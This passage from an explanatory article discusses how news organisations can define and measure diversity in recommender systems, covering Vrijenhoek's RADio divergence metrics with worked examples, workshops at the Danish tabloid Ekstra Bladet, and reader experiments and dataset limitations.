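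Researchers also have a strong interest in comparable measures. If every organisation defines diversity for itself, a developer can't show that one algorithm is generally better at providing it than another. Vrijenhoek acknowledges that standardisation makes such comparisons possible and lets newsrooms import ready-made software. Loecherbach and colleagues found little overlap between disciplines and called for a joint effort to define and benchmark media diversity and its sub-dimensions.

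The two positions are closer than they seem. Vrijenhoek and colleagues hope that their map will give people with different backgrounds a common vocabulary, and Vrijenhoek's later work uses a common formula that leaves the desired values open. Researchers could agree on how to measure the share of articles about each party without agreeing on the right share. The RecSys organisers similarly reported the categories that each system recommended, which made the systems comparable without declaring one mix correct. Vrijenhoek and colleagues add that software packages often implement even established measures differently. This calls for care with existing standards but hardly justifies abandoning them.

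Vrijenhoek accepts that working case by case rules out an off-the-shelf algorithm that "optimises for diversity" in any setting, and that news organisations will have to do much more of the work themselves. In the June 2026 interview, she said that editorial teams do not always have the staff for it. Research has also progressed slowly, and van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) still found a large gap between normative theory and technical work on diversity in news recommenders. A small newsroom may therefore have to choose between a crude standard measure and no measure at all.

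Finally, organisations that write their own definitions can choose ones that serve their interests. Vrijenhoek cites Munn, a critic of AI ethics, who argues that ethical principles for AI are so open to interpretation that companies can claim to follow them without changing what they do. At worst, the principles help companies avoid regulation. Vrijenhoek concedes that the same criticism applies to flexible diversity metrics, which an organisation could adjust until its system looks good, and says that safeguards need further research.

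Vrijenhoek replies that an organisation that defines a metric has to be explicit about what it cares about and how it measures it. If it publishes the definition, outsiders can examine it even without access to the code. A promise of equal attention for all parties gives a broadcaster's critics something more specific to dispute than a promise of "diverse recommendations", though they would also need data on the actual recommendations to check whether the broadcaster keeps it. An explicit definition can still be unambitious. At *Ekstra Bladet*, the workshop participants mostly kept to familiar ideas such as relevance and a mix of topics. Vrijenhoek also doubts that organisations, especially commercial ones that depend on advertising, will do enough by themselves to monitor how their recommenders affect society.

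## Turning a stated goal into a measurement

An organisation that has chosen a goal needs a way to check whether its recommender meets it. Vrijenhoek suggests comparing the distribution of some feature in the recommended list with a reference distribution. For example, each political party's share of the party mentions in the list could be compared with its share of seats in parliament. The divergence between the two distributions ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap.

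### One formula and four choices

Vrijenhoek and four co-authors published this method in 2022 as RADio, a framework of "rank-aware divergence metrics". In her dissertation, Vrijenhoek reduces it to four choices. An organisation decides which aspect to measure, which reference distribution to use, whether it wants a high or low divergence, and whether articles near the top of the list should count for more. The formula is

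$$D^*(P,Q)=\sum_x Q^*(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{P^*(x)}{Q^*(x)}\right), \qquad f(t)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(t+1)\log_2\frac{2}{t+1}+t\log_2 t\right]$$

If the aspect is political parties, *x* stands for each party in turn. *Q*(*x*) is the party's share of the recommended list and *P*(*x*) is its share of the reference distribution. When the two shares are equal, their ratio is 1 and *f* is 0, so the party adds nothing to the score. This *f* produces the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure from information theory that stays the same if *P* and *Q* are swapped.

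The asterisks stand for the optional rank weighting. With it, the first article counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on, because readers are less likely to see articles further down. In a list of ten, a small party with one article would therefore have about 34% of the total weight if that article came first and about 3% if it came last.

Without rank weighting, suppose that three parties hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the seats, and that a list of articles mentions parties thirty times. The scores would be as follows:

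| Mentions of the three parties | Divergence from seat shares | Divergence from equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 18, 9 and 3 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 10, 10 and 10 | 0.08 | 0 |

A broadcaster that wants proportional coverage would prefer the first list, and one that wants equal attention would prefer the second, even if they used the same software and agreed on every number in the table. Each must specify what to compare the list with before it can calculate a score, which intra-list distance does not require.

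The 0.08 is the sum of 0.0279 for the largest party, 0.0006 for the middle one and 0.0478 for the smallest. The smallest party contributes the most because its share would have to more than triple to reach a third. (The published RADio results use the square root of the divergence, which has the mathematical properties of a distance. On that scale, 0.08 becomes 0.28.)

Aiming for a high divergence is riskier than aiming for a low one, because very different lists can have similarly high scores. Suppose a third broadcaster wants to give small parties more attention than they usually get, so it looks for lists that diverge from the seat shares. A list that reverses the shares, with 10% of mentions for the largest party and 60% for the smallest, scores 0.29. But a list that mentions only the largest party scores 0.24, almost as high. The broadcaster would do better to use the reversed shares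 as its reference distribution and aim for a low divergence.

The formula also doesn't account for how similar the categories are. Vrijenhoek points out that two left-wing parties count as just as different from each other as the far left and the far right. And if a news site uses its own published articles as the reference, a low score only shows that the recommender reflects the site's coverage, however skewed that coverage is. In such cases, she suggests comparing the list with competitors' articles instead.

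### From the formula to actual articles

RADio applies the formula to five metrics, which Vrijenhoek and colleagues first proposed in *Recommenders with a mission* on the basis of Helberger's models of democracy:

| Metric | Aspect | Reference distribution | Example of a desired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Topic or reading difficulty | The user's reading history | Low, if articles should suit the reader |
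| Fragmentation | News stories | Other users' recommendations | Low, if everyone should know about the same events |
| Activation | Strength of emotion in the text | Available articles | High, if the news should move people to act |
| Representation | Political actors | Available articles | Low, if the list should reflect the site's coverage |
| Alternative Voices | People from minority and majority groups | Available articles | High, if minorities should get more attention than usual |

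Activation and Alternative Voices have the problem described above. A list can diverge from the available articles by being either more emotional or calmer, and by having either more or fewer minority voices.

Someone also has to label the articles. Vrijenhoek and her co-authors tested RADio on a public dataset from Microsoft News and used software to add most of the labels. For Alternative Voices, they counted a person in an article as a minority voice if the software could not match the person's name to a Wikipedia page. This rule would usually count a black cabinet minister as a majority voice and a white plumber as a minority voice. Vrijenhoek calls the labelling an imperfect approximation and says there were no correct labels to check it against.

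Even with good labels, small decisions change the scores. When she measured Calibration with the dataset's detailed subcategories instead of its broad categories, the average rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8. The recommendations were the same, so a score of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing how finely the organisation divided its articles.

Two pieces of software from 2025 calculate the metrics. One is a simplified version of the code, described in *RADio-* (Vrijenhoek, 2025), in which users can set the aspects and tactics themselves. The other is the Informfully toolkit. Vrijenhoek worries that developers will now run the metrics without understanding them or deciding what to do about the results.

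Even researchers who understand the method may use the same name for different measures. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) uses RADio to evaluate a recommender, but its version of Alternative Voices compares the frames of the recommended articles (the angles from which they present an issue) with those in the user's reading history. It does not measure whether the people in the articles belong to a minority. It may still be a good measure, but the two papers' scores for Alternative Voices are not comparable.

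### Four workshops at Ekstra Bladet

Vrijenhoek, Helberger, Hollink and de Vreese tried out the process at *Ekstra Bladet*, the Danish tabloid that hosted the 2024 RecSys Challenge. It is a commercial newspaper, unlike the public organisations in the interviews, and has more experience with recommender systems than most European publishers.

The researchers held four two-hour sessions with editorial, technical, business and strategy staff, with seven to ten people at each. In the first, they discussed the newspaper's mission and how a recommender could help or hinder it. In the second, they defined objectives for particular parts of the site. For example, a section of the front page should offer a good mix of current topics, while a recommender below an article should simply get people to read more. Only one editor attended this second session, along with four technical staff, which is a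 weakness in a process meant to start from editorial values.

In the third session, participants designed four metrics. The researchers then built a prototype with the newspaper's public dataset and compared four existing recommendation methods, including one that selected articles at random.

| Metric | What staff wanted | How the prototype measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic distribution | Each group of recommendations reflects the newspaper's mix | Divergence from the categories of all published articles (low is better) |
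| Surprise | Readers discover new interests | Divergence from the topics in the user's reading history (high is better) |
| Niche interests | Specialised stories find their readers | Share of articles from the quarter with the fewest page views (high is better) |
| Newsworthiness | Serious news appears at the top of the page | Share of hard news, such as politics, business and war (high is better there) |

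Only the first two use the divergence formula. For the others, a simple percentage was enough.

The measurements left out some of what the staff wanted. One participant said that a surprising article should have little in common with what the reader has read before, but should also show some sign of appealing to them. The prototype measured only the first part, so an article could score well even if it bored the reader. Staff also wanted to favour the newspaper's own articles over agency copy. The dataset does not record who produced an article, so the researchers used a label for articles behind the paywall instead. Vrijenhoek regards such compromises as a realistic part of the work, but "Diversity of What?" warns about cases like this one, where the available data determined what the metric measured.

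In the final session, a few months later, eight participants interpreted graphs of the results. They mostly read the graphs correctly, but without confidence. One said, "I think I'm not clever enough to interpret this", and a colleague felt the same. They were also unsure what they could do about a bad score. One participant wanted to follow the metrics alongside familiar site statistics for a long time, and others wanted to see how changing the algorithm would affect what readers got.

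The participants also rejected their own measure of newsworthiness. They asked whether the weather or crime counted as hard news, and decided that an article was newsworthy if its topic mattered at that moment. Drones, for example, had long been a niche topic but became breaking news when people spotted Russian drones over Copenhagen. The participants also doubted that page views could measure niche interests, because an unpopular article might just be bad.

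A better metric would need an up-to-date list of important and niche topics. The participants insisted that nobody at *Ekstra Bladet* would maintain one, and suggested using AI. Vrijenhoek sees a conflict between using AI and their wish to understand the metrics fully. The conflict may be smaller than she suggests, because editors could read and correct a list of topics without knowing how a language model had produced it, but they would still need time to check it.

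The participants did not want to monitor whether political parties received equal attention, which was the second broadcaster's goal in the example above. One of them saw that as a job for a public service. Their position fits *Ekstra Bladet*'s view of itself as a critic of people in power. The choice of aspect matters because the newspaper could score perfectly on all four of its metrics while one party dominated its political recommendations.

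Two earlier evaluations at the newspaper had made different choices. During the 2022 Danish election, Einarsson and colleagues compared readers who got personalised recommendations with readers who saw only the editors' front page. Those with recommendations read more soft news and, to a lesser extent, saw more about right-wing parties, although the effect was small. The workshop participants also cared about hard and soft news, but they had no editors' selection to compare against and wanted the share of hard news to depend on the position on the page. The other evaluation, the RecSys Challenge, ranked competitors only by how well they predicted clicks.

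These differences may come from the groups' different purposes rather than from confusion about the newspaper's values. Academics studying an election, organisers running a contest and staff planning a website would probably choose different metrics even if they agreed about journalism. But a manager who asked whether *Ekstra Bladet*'s recommender was working well could get three different answers.

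The workshops also complicate the advice to settle the goal before choosing a metric. The staff wanted serious news at the top, chose a metric for that goal, and realised what they had meant by "serious" only when they saw the result. The researchers had deliberately oversimplified the measure of niche interests to start a discussion. Vrijenhoek concludes that people find it easier to explain what they want when they have something concrete to criticise, and recommends repeated rounds of proposing, testing and refining.

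In one sense the goal still comes first, since the staff could reject the hard-news measure only because it didn't match an idea of newsworthiness they already had. If people have no such idea, or nobody asks them, a crude first version may become permanent. There were signs of this at *Ekstra Bladet*, where participants kept returning to article topic, which is familiar to journalists and already in the data. The workshops ended before anyone tested a second version, so it is unclear whether another round would have produced metrics the staff wanted to use. Some of the participants' reasoning also probably went unrecorded, because they talked among themselves in Danish, which the moderator does not speak.

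### Readers, effects and missing data

No readers took part in the interviews or workshops. Vrijenhoek accepts that future work must involve them, but argues that newsrooms have to define what to measure first. Editors are trained to balance the news, whereas several studies have found that readers struggle to tell diversified recommendations from ordinary ones. Readers also overestimate how much news they consume and hardly use a recommender's controls when they have them. Once newsrooms have working metrics, she would use the same methods to consult readers.

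This is a good reason not to make readers responsible for balancing their own news, but a weaker reason to delay consulting them. Someone who can't tell whether a list is diverse may still have a view on what it is for. And when the goal is for people to recognise themselves, as at the Dutch broadcaster and library, readers are the best judges of whether it has been met. The evidence that people ignore controls also casts some doubt on Vrijenhoek's own suggestion that giving communities a choice of algorithms may work better than collecting sensitive data about them.

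It is also uncertain whether a better score would change anything for readers. Mattis and colleagues tested this with 715 people in *It ain't easy* (2025). They varied the articles' use of activating language (low or high) and the space given to alternative voices (low, medium or high), then measured support for a policy, tolerance of the outcome and of other groups, and political participation. The effects were very small at best after controlling for people's backgrounds and existing attitudes, and extreme diversification may have made people less satisfied.

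Heitz, Lischka and colleagues had more encouraging results in an earlier experiment with a custom-built news app, reported in *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy* (2022). Diverse recommendations were about as useful to readers as ones based on their preferences, and were related to higher tolerance for opposing views. The two experiments diversified the news in different ways, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

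Mattis and colleagues exposed people to the articles only once, which would be unlikely to change their politics. Mattis's dissertation, *Nudging news engagement*, suggests that small effects on what people click may add up over time, but this is not a finding about attitudes. The study's result matters most to organisations that want diversity to make people more tolerant or politically active. A broadcaster that wants to treat parties fairly can meet its goal even if no viewer changes their mind.

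Researchers outside news organisations are also limited by the public datasets they depend on. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek found 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommendation model, and 98 of them used the Microsoft dataset, in which only about 30% of articles are in the news category. None of the four most-used datasets labels the viewpoints in articles, and only *Ekstra Bladet*'s includes the articles' full text.

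The datasets cover between two weeks and three months, and none includes a significant election. *Ekstra Bladet* chose its six weeks to avoid elections and holidays, because readers behave unusually then. That makes sense for a contest about predicting clicks, but it excludes the weeks when the balance between parties matters most for a metric such as Representation. Einarsson and colleagues could study an election only because they worked directly with the newspaper.

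van Drunen and Vrijenhoek argue that one more dataset would not be enough, since parties, social groups and important topics differ between countries and change over time. They want governments to help provide the data, in collaboration with public service media. Existing European law does little to bring this about. The EU's Data Governance Act requires public bodies to make it easier for others to reuse their data, but it exempts public service broadcasters and cultural institutions.
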